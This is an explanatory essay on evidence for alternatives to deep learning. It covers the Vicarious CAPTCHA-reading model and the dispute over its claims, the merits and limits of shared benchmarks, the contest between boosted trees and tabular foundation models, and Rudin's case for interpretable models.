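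LeCun was an interested party, because his own kind of method had just won the contest he recommended, but his main point was sound. George had published the test images but not the program, so nobody could confirm the 90 per cent. Luis von Ahn, a co-inventor of the CAPTCHA, had heard as many as fifty such claims in ten years and told Scientific American that it was hard to tell how much better this one was.

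LeCun's dismissal of the task was less convincing. Touching, overlapping letters are a real problem, because a program must recognise them to separate them, but cannot easily recognise them until they are separated. Even so, by April 2014 Google researchers already had a neural network that read the hardest category of reCAPTCHA with 99.8 per cent accuracy. Google owned reCAPTCHA and generated the images itself, so this result also came from its own test.

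### What the Recursive Cortical Network did

Vicarious published the Recursive Cortical Network (RCN) in *Science* in October 2017. RCN is a probabilistic graphical model, a set of variables joined by links that record how well their values fit together. Despite its name, it is not a neural network of the usual kind. *Cortical Microcircuits from a Generative Vision Model* (George, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes one part of RCN that models the outlines of objects and another that models their surfaces, so the model can recognise the shape of a letter whatever its colour or texture.

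The outlines form a hierarchy in which short line segments combine into corners, and corners combine into whole letters. Each segment or corner can shift a little, which lets the model tolerate distortion. Sideways links between neighbouring parts keep the shifted pieces joined in a continuous line. Without these links, the model could still accept an A whose pieces had drifted apart.

To read an image, the model first works up from the edges to find letters that might be present. It then works back down from the strongest candidates, checking which edges each letter would account for. *From CAPTCHA to Commonsense* (George, Lázaro-Gredilla and Guntupalli, 2020) gives the example of a stretch of a word that fits an "m" well on its own. In the context of the whole word, "un" accounts for the same strokes better, so the model drops the "m". Ordinary convolutional networks make only a single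 pass from pixels to answer.

These built-in assumptions, an inductive bias, reduced the amount of training the model needed. *The Construction of Reality in an AI* (2023) notes that it learned from clean letters in representative fonts, whereas neural CAPTCHA breakers learned from large sets of distorted ones. Live Science's *Robot Cracks Those Curvy Captchas in Minutes* reports that training took minutes and used a few hundred example characters.

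The accuracy was lower than the 2013 headline figure. Vicarious' *Common Sense, Cortex, and CAPTCHA* (2017) reports that one model read 66.6 per cent of reCAPTCHAs, 64.4 per cent of those from BotDetect, 57.4 per cent from Yahoo and 57.1 per cent from PayPal. Accuracy reached up to 90 per cent only when the company optimised a model for a single style. The security claim still held, because these rates were far above the 1 per cent at which a CAPTCHA counts as ineffective. But people solved 87.4 per cent of the reCAPTCHAs, according to Inside Science's *BRIEF* (2017), so on the broader test the software was much less accurate than people.

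Vicarious kept part of George's promise about standard benchmarks. It tested the RCN on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that LeCun helped to create, and on a benchmark for reading text in photographs, where it said the model needed 300 times less training data than its rivals. For the robustness results, Vicarious made its own tests. It added the noise and occlusions to the digits, and it made the CAPTCHAs on which convolutional networks failed when the letters moved slightly further apart. The company's list of datasets for the paper does not include ImageNet, which LeCun had named.

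This time the company released code and data, including 500 reCAPTCHA images for training and 5,000 for testing. Fourteen months later a neural network beat the RCN on this data. In *Accurate, Data-Efficient, Unconstrained Text Recognition with Convolutional Neural Networks*, Yousef, Hussain and Mohammed (2018) trained a convolutional network on 475 of the 500 training images and used the other 25 for validation. They also trained it on randomly stretched, warped and colour-inverted copies of the same images, a technique called data augmentation.

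| Reader | Learned from | reCAPTCHAs read correctly |
|---|---|---|
| RCN | Clean letters in standard fonts | 66.6% |
| Convolutional network | 475 CAPTCHAs | 78.3% |
| Same network with augmentation | 475 CAPTCHAs and altered copies | 87.1% |
| Larger network with augmentation | 475 CAPTCHAs and altered copies | 87.7% |
| People | – | 87.4% |

The networks also had the harder task, because they had to tell capital letters from small ones, while the scores for the RCN and for people ignored the difference. With only 5,000 images, the larger network's lead over people could be chance, but its 21-point lead over the RCN is far too large for that. The result undermined Vicarious's claim that neural networks needed vastly more data for this task. Vicarious had compared the RCN with networks whose designers had plenty of data and little reason to use less, which made them a weak baseline for a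 claim about sample efficiency.

Yousef and colleagues did not test all of Vicarious's claims. Their network was trained and tested on real reCAPTCHAs of the same style, while the RCN had to generalise from clean letters. They also did not repeat the test with wider spacing, so the RCN may still have been more robust.

George and colleagues conceded in 2020 that one model for many tasks might be worse at each than a model optimised for that task. They expected the general model to win in the longer term because it needs less data and generalises better. That has not happened in computer vision, where neural networks still hold the leading results. Alphabet bought Vicarious in 2022 and merged it into Intrinsic, its robotics software business. In neuroscience, George, Lavin and colleagues used the RCN to predict what particular layers of cells in the visual cortex do. *A detailed theory of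 thalamic and cortical microcircuits for predictive visual inference* has the same aim, and argues that a theory of the cortex should come with algorithms that solve problems the brain can solve.

### Numenta and its benchmark

The mailing list that preserved LeCun's post belonged to Numenta, a company that Jeff Hawkins founded in 2005 with George and Donna Dubinsky to build software based on principles taken from the cortex. George left in 2010 to start Vicarious. Ian Danforth, a member of the list, called the dispute "a cautionary tale for our community" and said that Numenta's software needed replicable results, at least as good as any others, on accepted problems and datasets. He regretted that, until the software had also done well on the classic problems, other researchers might overlook strengths such as its ability to learn continuously from a stream of data.

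Hawkins wrote that Numenta should test its algorithm and show what it could and could not do, but should promise little and ignore other people's claims. He thought there was only one way to build intelligent machines, which would involve continuous learning, hierarchies and patterns in which few units are active at once, so "Time is on our side." Thirteen years later, the strongest AI systems are transformers that do most of their learning before release. Hawkins was speaking of 20 to 50 years, so his prediction could still come true, but the evidence so far is against it. In the meantime, outsiders can't use this kind of confidence to tell a good idea from a bad one.

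Numenta later built a public test for the kind of problem its software was supposed to be good at. The Numenta Anomaly Benchmark, released in 2015, consists of 58 series of measurements, such as server loads, the temperature of an industrial machine and demand for taxis in New York. A detector has to raise an alarm when something unusual happens. It scores more for an early alarm than a late one and loses points for false alarms. It may not look ahead in the data or use different settings for each series. A perfect detector scores 100 and one that never raises an alarm scores 0. Numenta's own detector scored about 70, against 47 for one published by Twitter and 11 for random alarms.

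Numenta created the Numenta Anomaly Benchmark itself, and the scoring rewards early warning and continuous learning, which Numenta's own method was built for. But the company published the data and scoring code and invited competitors, and one outside entry scored almost as high as Numenta's method. A self-made test can become a standard one in this way, once rivals use it seriously.

Public benchmarks can also be flawed. In 2020 Renjie Wu and Eamonn Keogh criticised several popular collections for anomaly detection, including Numenta's. They found that a single line of code could detect many of the anomalies, that some series contained unrealistically many anomalies, and that some labels were wrong. In its taxi data, Numenta had labelled events such as Thanksgiving and a blizzard, but Wu and Keogh pointed out that Independence Day and Labor Day disturbed the pattern just as much and had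 no label. A detector that noticed those holidays would lose points for false alarms. Outsiders could find these faults only because the data were public.

Hawkins's ideas continue in the Thousand Brains Project, which Numenta started in 2024 and is now an independent non-profit organisation. Its system, Monty, consists of modules that each learn three-dimensional models of objects by moving a small sensor over them, and then vote on what an object is. In 2025 Niels Leadholm and colleagues reported that Monty could recognise household objects and their orientation, and learn new objects one after another without forgetting the old ones, using far less computation than the deep learning systems they compared it with. The objects came from YCB, a public collection that robotics researchers share, but the project set the task and ran the competing deep learning systems itself. The results make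 a reasonable case for further work on Monty, but they do not establish that it is better than deep learning, because no rival group has yet tried to beat it on the same task.

### What a shared test adds

On a standard benchmark, many competitors have tuned their own methods for the test. In the 2012 ImageNet competition, the Tokyo, Oxford and Xerox groups each submitted the best system they could build. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton didn't have to run anyone else's method, so nobody could accuse them of running it badly. On a self-made test, the inventor usually has to run the rival methods too, with less expertise in them and less motive to spend weeks on their settings. Neural recommenders of the 2010s beat simple methods this way, but the simple methods outperformed most of them once properly tuned.

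A shared test also prevents the inventor from choosing the task. Suppose two methods are equally good overall, but the difference between their scores on any one task varies by chance, with a standard deviation of 2 points. An inventor who tries both on eight tasks and publishes only the most favourable result can expect to report a lead of about 2.8 points. This can happen without cheating, because inventors tend to design a method with certain problems in mind, try it on those first, and drop the tasks where it does badly. Gameworld 10k, which the company behind the game-playing agent AXIOM created to test its own agent, raises this concern even if the company ran every comparison carefully.

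Finally, other people can check a benchmark result and try to beat it. Vicarious's 90 per cent went unchallenged for four years because nobody had the program. Once the company released a fixed training set and test set, a rival group needed only those files to show that its own network was better.

### Objections to standard benchmarks

One objection to standard benchmarks is that a field can overfit to them. When thousands of researchers use the same test photographs for years and build on whatever scores best, the field gradually tunes its methods to those photographs, even if each team behaves well. The ImageNet organisers hid the test labels and limited how often a team could submit answers, but teams could still learn something from each score. In 2015 the organisers barred a team from the Chinese company Baidu for a year because it had used many accounts to submit far more often than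 the rules allowed.

In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues tested whether models had overfit to ImageNet's test set. They collected new photographs by following ImageNet's original procedure and ran existing models on them. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the models stayed in almost the same order, and those that had done better on the old test had even larger leads on the new one. Slightly harder photographs explain this pattern better than overfitting does. A score on an old public test may therefore overstate how well a model will do in practice and still be a good guide to which of two models is better. With language models, data leakage can inflate old scores further.

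Standard benchmarks can also saturate, meaning that the best methods score so close to the maximum that the test can no longer separate them. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports that the winning error on ImageNet fell from 16.4 per cent in 2012 to 6.7 in 2014, 3.57 in 2015 and 2.25 in 2017, after which the organisers retired the classification contest. A trained person's error rate is about 5 per cent. A high score on ImageNet today still shows that a new method works, but a lead of a few tenths of a point is weak evidence that it is better than another.

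As methods improve, the field has to keep replacing its tests, usually with harder ones, as when ARC-AGI-2 followed ARC-AGI-1. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) grades benchmarks for language models on how well they separate models, how far they are from saturation and how widely developers use them. A popular benchmark is not necessarily still informative. MathVista, which tests mathematical reasoning about pictures, has 18 recorded uses but scores only 0.17 for distance from saturation, while HealthBench, a medical test, has four recorded uses and scores 0.40.

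Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues argued in *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) that a method can look superior for reasons unrelated to its quality, above all because the community happened to settle on tasks that suit it. They showed in several fields that choosing different tasks from the same pool could change which method ranked first. Researchers then focus on the winning method and give less attention to ideas that the chosen tasks did not favour. A related argument, the hardware lottery, is that a method's success also depends on the computer chips available.

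Suppose method A beats method B on five of eight tasks, and a committee with no stake in the result picks three of the eight at random for a benchmark. B wins at least two of the three in 16 of the 56 possible choices, so the committee will name the weaker method as the winner about 29 per cent of the time. ImageNet may be a real case, since a contest with over a million labelled photographs suited methods that need a lot of data.

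A single benchmark is weak evidence, as the argument shows, but that does not make self-made tests any better. A committee with no stake in the result picks a benchmark that favours B in 16 cases out of 56, while B's inventor can pick one of those 16 every time. The remedies all make the shared tests broader. They are to test on many tasks, to report the result for each task as well as the average, and to agree on the selection before anyone sees the scores.

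The lottery argument does support Danforth's worry that a good method may have strengths that no accepted test measures. In *Yann LeCun*, an AI Podcast interview some years after the Vicarious dispute, the host reminded LeCun of his advice to ask anyone who claimed to have solved general intelligence for their error rate on MNIST or ImageNet. LeCun called this "a little dated" and agreed that new ideas may not yet have a benchmark. He said that establishing one is part of the process, but still held that the community as a whole must have accepted the test.

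In his view, the task did not have to be practical. His example was bAbI, a set of artificial puzzles that colleagues at Facebook wrote to test whether a program could reason and use a working memory. He thought it had been very useful. He also named a kind of problem that the older benchmarks did not suit. What a robot sees as it moves through a house depends on its own actions, so a fixed set of test images cannot measure how well it explores. Researchers were building simulated houses and games to test this.

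## Do decision trees outperform neural networks on tables of data?

For years, tabular data gave the best evidence that an alternative could outperform deep learning. Gradient-boosted trees were the usual choice for loan files, patient records and sales tables, and they beat neural networks trained on the same data in several independent comparisons. Since 2025, pretrained neural networks have predicted more accurately than carefully tuned trees on the main shared benchmarks for tables of up to about 100,000 rows. Older methods still lead on larger tables and when the rows to predict come from a new place or group, but the leader in those cases is often an ordinary neural network rather than a tree ensemble.

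### How boosted trees work

A decision tree sorts the rows of a table into groups using yes-or-no tests, each on a single column. Every row in a group gets the same prediction, which for a numerical target is the average target value of the training rows in that group. To build the tree, an algorithm tries every column and every threshold and keeps the split that gives the smallest total squared error. It then splits each group in the same way until it reaches a limit, such as a maximum depth.

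A single deep tree tends to memorise its training data, so the stronger methods combine many trees. A random forest builds hundreds of them on random samples of the data and averages their predictions. Gradient boosting builds small trees one after another and adds them up:

new prediction = old prediction + step size × output of a small tree fitted to the remaining errors

Suppose a table has four rows in which x is 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the target y is 2, 4, 10 and 12. Boosting starts by predicting the mean, 7, for every row. The errors (true value minus prediction) are −5, −3, 3 and 5, and their mean square is (25 + 9 + 9 + 25) / 4 = 17.

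The algorithm then fits a tree with one split to these errors. Splitting between x = 2 and x = 3 leaves squared errors that sum to 4, while splitting off the first or last row leaves a sum of about 35, so the tree splits at x = 2.5. It outputs −4 for the two rows on the left and 4 for the two on the right. With a step size of one half, the predictions become 5, 5, 9 and 9, and the mean squared error falls to 5. The next tree makes the same split on the new errors (−3, −1, 1 and 3) and outputs −2 and 2, which lowers the mean squared error to 2.

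| | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 | x = 4 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 2 | 4 | 10 | 12 | – |
| Start (the mean) | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 17 |
| After tree 1 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 9 | 5 |
| After tree 2 | 4 | 4 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| After tree 3 | 3 | 4.33 | 10.33 | 10.33 | 1 |

After two trees, only the first and last rows still have errors, so the third tree splits off one of them (the first, in the table). With a step size of 1, the first tree alone would have brought the error down to 1. Practitioners still prefer small steps, often 0.1 or less, and hundreds of trees, because this limits how much any one tree's accidental splits affect predictions for new rows.

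The "gradient" in gradient boosting is the same idea used to train neural networks. If error is measured as half the squared difference between prediction and truth, its slope with respect to the prediction is the prediction minus the truth. The remaining error, truth minus prediction, is therefore the slope with its sign reversed. Gradient descent moves a network's weights against the slope, while boosting moves the predictions against it and fits a tree to those moves so that they can be applied to new rows. For yes-or-no targets the program measures error differently, but it still fits each tree to the slopes.

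The example also shows a weakness of tree ensembles, which do not continue a trend beyond the range of their training data. The model gives x = 100 the same prediction as x = 4 because both fall on the same side of every split.

### Why trees suit irregular tables

A table may hold incomes from zero to several million, ages, postcodes and a column that is mostly empty. Trees need little preparation for such data because a split depends only on the order of the values in a column. If an analyst replaces every income with its logarithm, the thresholds change but the training rows stay in the same groups. Making the highest income ten times larger would not change the groups either. A neural network multiplies each value by a weight, so an extreme value can dominate the sum unless the analyst rescales the column first.

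Trees also represent sudden jumps easily. If a benefit stops at an income of 30,000, one split captures it, whereas a network tends to learn a gradual curve. A column that predicts nothing rarely offers the best split, so a tree ensemble mostly ignores it. When a value is missing, XGBoost sends the row down whichever branch gave smaller errors in training. These properties form an inductive bias that suits many business and medical tables, and a network has to learn similar behavior from the data.

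### The early comparisons

In 2021 Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Amitai Armon of Intel compared XGBoost with four deep networks on 11 datasets. Nine of the datasets came from the papers that had introduced three of the networks, and none of those papers had used the other two. Each of the three networks tended to do best on the datasets from its own paper, so the networks' published wins had depended on the tests their inventors chose. On 8 of the 11 datasets, XGBoost beat the networks whose inventors had not used that dataset. XGBoost also needed much less tuning, but combining it with the networks gave better results than using it alone.

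Léo Grinsztajn, Edouard Oyallon and Gaël Varoquaux ran a larger comparison in 2022. They took 45 datasets, limited the training data to about 10,000 rows, and tried hundreds of settings for each method, using about 20,000 hours of computing. Trees stayed ahead of neural networks however many settings were tried.

They also altered the data to find out why the trees did better. When they smoothed the training targets, so that jumps became gradual, the trees got worse and the networks hardly changed. Adding columns of random numbers hurt a multilayer perceptron more than it hurt the trees. When they mixed all the columns together with a random rotation, which destroys the separate meaning of columns such as "age" and "income", the networks did better than the trees. This suggests that a large part of the trees' advantage comes from splitting on one column at a time.

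The selection of the 45 datasets removed complications such as unbalanced classes, very large numbers of columns and differences in size, which is why *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) does not use them. Results on these datasets therefore provide little evidence about very small or very large tables.

In 2023, Duncan McElfresh and colleagues compared 19 methods on 176 classification datasets. They found that on many datasets the gap between trees and networks was negligible, or smaller than the gain from lightly tuning a boosted-tree model. Trees did better where columns were skewed or had extreme values. But the best method on average was an early version of TabPFN, a pretrained network, even though it could use only 3,000 training rows.

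Other papers disagreed with one another. *OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) lists three studies that favoured trees and four that favoured networks. No two used the same collection of datasets, and some used only 5 or 11. All four that favoured networks promoted a network or a way of training one.

### How a tabular foundation model predicts

A boosted-tree program learns each new table from scratch, whereas a tabular foundation model has already learned from a vast number of artificial tables how columns and targets tend to be related. *Seldon TFM family* (2026), a report by Neuralk-AI, a French company that makes such models, describes how they are usually built.

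To make one artificial table, a program draws a random diagram of variables, with arrows showing which variables influence which. It gives each variable a random formula that computes its value from the variables pointing to it, plus some noise. Each run of the formulas produces one row. Some variables become the columns and one becomes the target. The program then hides the target in some rows, the network predicts the hidden values from the rest of the table, and gradient descent adjusts the network's weights. Each new table comes from a new diagram with new formulas, so the network cannot succeed by memorising any one relationship.

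After pretraining, the network's weights stay fixed, and it predicts the missing answers of a real table in a single pass, without tuning. *TabPFN-3* (2026), a report by Prior Labs, the company that develops TabPFN, describes a later version whose last step for classification is a weighted vote. The network compares the new row with every training row, weights each training row by its similarity to the new one, and adds up the weights for each class. This resembles a kernel method, except that TabPFN-3 learned its measure of similarity.

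The training has a precise target. Over many artificial tables, the lowest possible error comes from averaging over all the processes that could have produced the table:

best prediction = sum over processes of (probability of the process, given the table) × (its prediction for the new row)

Suppose that two equally common processes generate all the artificial loan tables. In process A borrowers repay 90 per cent of loans, and in process B they repay 50 per cent. A new table shows three loans, all repaid. The chance of this is 0.9³ = 0.729 under A and 0.5³ = 0.125 under B, so the probability that the table came from A is 0.729 / 0.854, or about 0.85. The best estimate of the chance that a fourth loan will be repaid is then 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.5, or about 0.84. The network learns to approximate this calculation, for far more complicated processes, because doing so minimises its training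 error.

The artificial tables therefore supply the inductive bias, and designers have used them to copy the strengths of trees. Researchers trained TabICL, a rival of TabPFN, partly on artificial tables generated with tree ensembles. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes a network that also receives each value's rank within its column, which stays the same if an analyst takes logarithms of the column.

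A model of this kind can fail on patterns that its artificial tables did not contain. Neuralk-AI built a table in which the answer depends on whether an even or odd number of eight yes-or-no columns are "yes", then flipped 5 per cent of the labels. The best possible accuracy was 95.4 per cent. Neuralk-AI's two models and one from Xiaomi reached it, and Google's TabFM came close. Kumo-Tabular, one of the strongest models on real tables, reached only 67.4 per cent, and the rest did worse. Neuralk-AI did not test trees on this table, but trees that choose one split at a time also have difficulty learning such patterns, because no column alone helps predict the answer.

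Models trained only on artificial tables cannot have memorised the rows of a public benchmark, as a language model might, so their benchmark results are stronger evidence in that respect.

### TabArena

The main shared benchmark is *TabArena*, which its maintainers keep updating. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) chose 51 datasets for it from 1,053 candidates. The task is to predict a class in 38 of them and a number in the other 13, and the tables have up to 100,000 rows. At launch, boosted trees were still strong contenders. Ordinary neural networks had caught up when they had more tuning time and used ensembling, which averages the predictions of several good settings. Foundation models did best on the smaller tables.

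TabArena ranks methods by Elo, a rating system from chess, and sets a random forest with default settings at 1,000 points. On the usual scale,

expected share of wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−lead / 400))

so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64 per cent of comparisons, and a lead of 400 points about 91 per cent.

TabPFN-3 appeared in May 2026. Prior Labs reports that it won 80 per cent of TabArena comparisons against XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, although these three tree programs were tuned and ensembled and TabPFN-3 was not. Prior Labs also reports that it won 56 per cent of comparisons against AutoGluon's strongest setting, which spends four hours automatically tuning and combining many models, including an earlier TabPFN.

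Google's TabFM did better still, with a reported 1,769 points on classification and 2,055 on predicting numbers, against 1,642 and 1,867 for TabPFN-3 (Kong, Ilan and colleagues, 2026, *TabFM*). No single tree ensemble reached the top twelve on either list. The highest conventional model on both was RealMLP, a carefully configured multilayer perceptron, in twelfth place, so a neural network would have been ahead of the trees even without the foundation models.

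Kong and colleagues improved the scores further by letting Gemini, Google's language model, write programs that prepare each table for TabFM. For a dataset on the noise of aircraft wings, the program calculated the Reynolds number, which engineers use to describe a flow. The median error fell by 2.1 per cent on datasets where the chosen program changed the table and by 0.3 per cent where it did not. These gains are probably a little too high, because the program was chosen using most of the rows in each dataset, and some of those rows were later used as test data when the same table was divided differently.

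By 16 November 2026 the TabArena leaderboard had 109 entries from 59 models. Neuralk-AI reports that its Seldon model was fourth with 1,904 points. The three entries above it included LimiX-2, 94 points ahead of Seldon, and NVIDIA's Kumo-Tabular, 67 points ahead. The top four entries' margins of error overlap, so their order is uncertain. The default versions of XGBoost, LightGBM and random forests were below the top twelve.

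TabArena has a conflict of interest. Four of its seven authors (Nick Erickson, Lennart Purucker, David Salinas and Frank Hutter) also appear in the long author list of TabPFN-3, and a fifth, David Holzmüller, is a co-author of RealMLP and TabICLv2. They chose the datasets and the range of settings to try for the tree programs. But the data and code are public, and competitors now do well on the benchmark. Seldon, for example, wins more than half of its comparisons with TabPFN-3.5. Grinsztajn and Varoquaux, who made the older case for trees, have since worked on neural networks, Grinsztajn as first author of the TabPFN-3 report and Varoquaux as a co-author of TabICLv2.

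A more serious worry is that the developers of dozens of models watch their scores on the same 51 datasets. An outside test gives some reassurance, though only in one field. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 datasets for predicting whether borrowers default, and 27 methods on 7 datasets for predicting what share of a loan the lender loses after a default. Boosted trees had been the strongest machine-learning method in this field, but TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2 achieved the best average results without tuning. Their advantage was largest when data were scarce or defaults were rare.

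Companies' own benchmarks deserve less weight. Neuralk-AI's best model ranks first on the company's private benchmark of 124 classification datasets. A version for industrial uses leaves out datasets where boosted trees already score close to the maximum, which removes some of the trees' best results. *When trees still beat tabular foundation models*, an article in the Mindful Modeler newsletter, puts the win rate of recent foundation models on Neuralk-AI's benchmark at about 83 per cent, close to the 80 per cent on TabArena, a shared benchmark.

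### Three thousand datasets

OmniTabBench, published in April 2026, seems to contradict these results. Jiang and colleagues collected 8,558 datasets from three public websites and kept 3,030 after filtering them with a language model and automatic rules. They ran eight models with default settings. TabPFN's second version, released in January 2025, could handle 1,815 of the datasets. On these, the best tree program won 31.6 per cent of the time, the best ordinary network 33.9 per cent and TabPFN 34.5 per cent. They conclude that no family of models dominates.

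The near-tie depends on how the study counted wins. For each dataset, it compared the best test score among three tree programs, the best among four networks, and the score of a single TabPFN. A family with more models has more chances to score highest by luck. If all eight models were equally good and their scores varied independently, each family would win in proportion to its number of models.

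| Family | Models entered | Expected share if all models were equal | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 3 | 37.5% | 31.6% |
| Ordinary neural networks | 4 | 50.0% | 33.9% |
| TabPFN (second version) | 1 | 12.5% | 34.5% |

The calculation is rough, because the three tree programs often make similar predictions and so give their family fewer than three independent chances to win. Even so, TabPFN won far more often than it would have if all eight models were equally good. A user also can't pick the best of the three tree programs by looking at the test answers. When Jiang and colleagues ranked the eight models individually, TabPFN had the best average rank. Their results therefore agree with TabArena better than the headline suggests, and they used a version of TabPFN several releases older than the current one.

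Default settings could have hurt both the trees and the networks. The tree programs stopped at 100 trees, and tuning usually helps them. Jiang and colleagues also cut off the lowest and highest 5 per cent of values in most numerical columns and evened out the rest before giving the data to any model. This helps ordinary networks, which handle extreme values badly, and removes some of the trees' natural advantage.

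The collection is large enough to test how the number of datasets in a benchmark affects its rankings. Jiang and colleagues drew random subsets of the datasets and ranked the models on each one. With fewer than 50 datasets, the rankings varied widely, and a tree program or an ordinary network sometimes came first. This alone could easily explain why the early studies, with 5 or 11 datasets, disagreed. TabArena's 51 datasets are close to that minimum, although careful selection and repeated splits make each one more informative.

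Jiang and colleagues also compared the datasets each family won. Those won by TabPFN averaged about 2,800 rows, those won by trees 6,100 and those won by ordinary networks 8,300. Trees did best on tables with more skewed columns, as McElfresh had found. Ordinary networks did best on tables with many categorical columns, such as job titles or product codes. These made up 57 per cent of the columns in the tables ordinary networks won, compared with 44 per cent in those trees won.

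The selection was automatic and nobody checked the 3,030 datasets by hand, so some may be built around questions that no real user would ask. The paper's example instruction to its language model pairs a description of earthquake records with column names from a table of films, though this may be only a mistake in the illustration.

### Large tables, later dates and new groups

All of the tests so far divide rows between training and test data at random. Whether that is realistic depends on how people will use the model. An investigator looking for fraud among last year's transactions can test a model on randomly chosen transactions from that year. A bank that wants to block fraud tomorrow should train on earlier transactions and test on later ones. A hospital that wants to use a model developed elsewhere should test it on patients from hospitals that contributed no training data. This is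 called a grouped test.

Rezaee argues that trees and ordinary networks are still competitive or better outside small and medium-sized tables with random splits, citing a study of 142 datasets with all three kinds of test. He almost certainly means *Beyond IID* (Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues, 2026), which matches in design and number of datasets. ("IID" stands for independent and identically distributed, and describes data that a random split suits.) The team went through 1,128 datasets by hand and rejected most of them, often because they were duplicates or did not represent a real application. They compared three foundation models with eight conventional methods, and tuned each conventional method by trying 25 random settings.

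The foundation models were significantly better on half of the datasets, and at least one matched the best conventional method on another fifth. Conventional methods were clearly better on the remaining 42. Many of these datasets were large, came from grouped or time-ordered tests, or had very many columns or categories.

These properties often occur together, so Purucker and colleagues fitted a linear model to separate their effects. Only two, having more than 100,000 training rows and requiring a grouped test, significantly affected how well the best foundation model ranked. Time order seemed harmful mainly because 57 per cent of the time-ordered datasets had more than 100,000 rows, compared with 8 per cent of the others. Using the wrong kind of test can also change how the methods rank. When the team used random splits on two datasets that needed grouped ones, the agreement between the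 old and new rankings was only 0.49 and 0.60, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

The evidence from shifted data does not clearly favour trees over neural networks in general. Boosted trees were among the conventional methods that led on grouped and large tables, but tuning and ensembling helped neural networks such as RealMLP the most. Prior Labs reports that in September 2026 tuned perceptrons still had the highest scores on this benchmark's grouped, time-ordered and large datasets.

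The newer models have narrowed these gaps. Prior Labs trained TabPFN-3.5 on artificial tables that included grouped tests, and it ranked first on the benchmark overall. On tables of up to 100,000 rows, it matched the best conventional methods in grouped and time-ordered tests. But the comparison was unequal on some grouped datasets, where Prior Labs gave its own models a column identifying each row's group, which the benchmark normally removes.

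Evidence on the largest tables conflicts. Prior Labs tested TabPFN-3 on 13 datasets of its own choosing, with 100,000 to one million training rows and at most 200 columns, and found it more accurate than boosted trees tuned for eight hours. On the 22 datasets in *Beyond IID* with more than 100,000 rows, the same model performed far worse than the best conventional methods. The *Beyond IID* result is better evidence because it covers more datasets and outsiders can check how they were selected. Several members of the *Beyond IID* team also work for Prior Labs, so they had no reason to make TabPFN-3 look bad.

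### What still favours trees

The clearest remaining advantage of decision trees is that they scale better to large tables. A foundation model compares the rows of the training table with one another, and TabPFN-3.5's computation grows with the square of the number of rows once a table passes about 128,000 rows, whereas the computation needed to fit boosted trees grows roughly in proportion to the rows. Foundation models are also limited by their pretraining. Kong and colleagues pretrained TabFM on tables of no more than 16,384 rows and 100 columns, so it has to extrapolate to anything larger or use a sample of the rows.

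Trained trees also need little computation to make a prediction, because an ordinary processor only has to follow a short path through each tree. TabPFN-3 takes about 107 seconds to process a million training rows on one NVIDIA H100 chip, and by default it repeats this for eight variations of the table. It can store the result and then answer later queries in milliseconds, but the stored data take up about 7 gigabytes per variation. According to Neuralk-AI, the fastest of TabArena's ten best entries typically predicts 1,000 rows in less than a tenth of a second, while the slowest takes more than 8 seconds. However, a foundation model skips the hours of tuning that a tree program needs to reach its best score.

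Licences also affect which models businesses can use. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are free for commercial use. Anyone can download the weights of TabPFN-3.5, but using the model or its outputs in production requires a paid agreement. The larger Seldon model is licensed only for non-commercial research and evaluation.

Foundation models and trees can also be combined through distillation, in which a large model predicts the target for many rows and a small model trains on those predictions. This can work better than training the small model on the original answers, because a prediction of "70 per cent likely to default" carries more information than "yes" or "no". Prior Labs' *TabPFN-2.5 Model Report* introduced a tool that distils the network, for a single table, into either a compact network or a tree ensemble, and TabPFN-3 supports it too. The company says that the result keeps most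 of the accuracy and runs on an ordinary processor in less than a millisecond, and recommends it for users whose regulators insist on familiar types of model. The distilled ensemble makes its predictions entirely with decision trees, so it counts as an alternative to deep learning in use, although it was trained on a neural network's predictions.

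## Do interpretable models give up accuracy?

On tabular data, the best interpretable models usually give up a little accuracy. On the TabArena benchmark, the strongest one does worse than well-tuned boosted trees in about seven comparisons out of ten, but its errors are only about 4 per cent larger. The gap to the newest tabular foundation models is several times wider, and on raw images and text interpretable models are not competitive. The main reason to accept lower accuracy is that people who can follow a model's whole calculation may catch mistakes that don't show up in any accuracy score.

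### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known case for interpretable models. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, objected to the common practice in courts and hospitals of using a model that nobody can follow and relying on post-hoc explanations of its predictions.

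Rudin argues that such an explanation cannot be completely faithful, because if it reproduced the original calculation exactly, users would not need the original. An explanation that agrees with the black box in 90 per cent of cases is wrong in the other 10 per cent, and a user can't tell which cases those are.

An explanation that always agrees with a model's predictions may still rely on different inputs from the model. COMPAS is a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple statistical model to COMPAS scores and concluded that they depended on race, even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that the real formula does not seem to be linear and that race is correlated with age and criminal history, so the simple model may have attributed an effect of age to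 race. The company keeps the formula secret, so outsiders could not check. ProPublica also found that Black defendants who were not arrested again were about twice as likely as white ones to have had a high score, a finding that does not depend on the disputed model.

An explanation can also leave out too much. Heat maps that show which pixels influenced an image classifier often highlight the edges of objects regardless of the label. Rudin shows two nearly identical maps for one photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute".

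Complicated models are also prone to clerical errors. COMPAS uses more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks independently mistype each one 1 per cent of the time, about 73 per cent of forms (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) will contain at least one error.

Rudin also claims that when data are structured and have meaningful columns, such as age or number of missed payments, simple models are usually about as accurate as complex ones after careful preparation of the data. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Her team gained much more by reading the models to find and correct faults in the data, and its most accurate models were simple.

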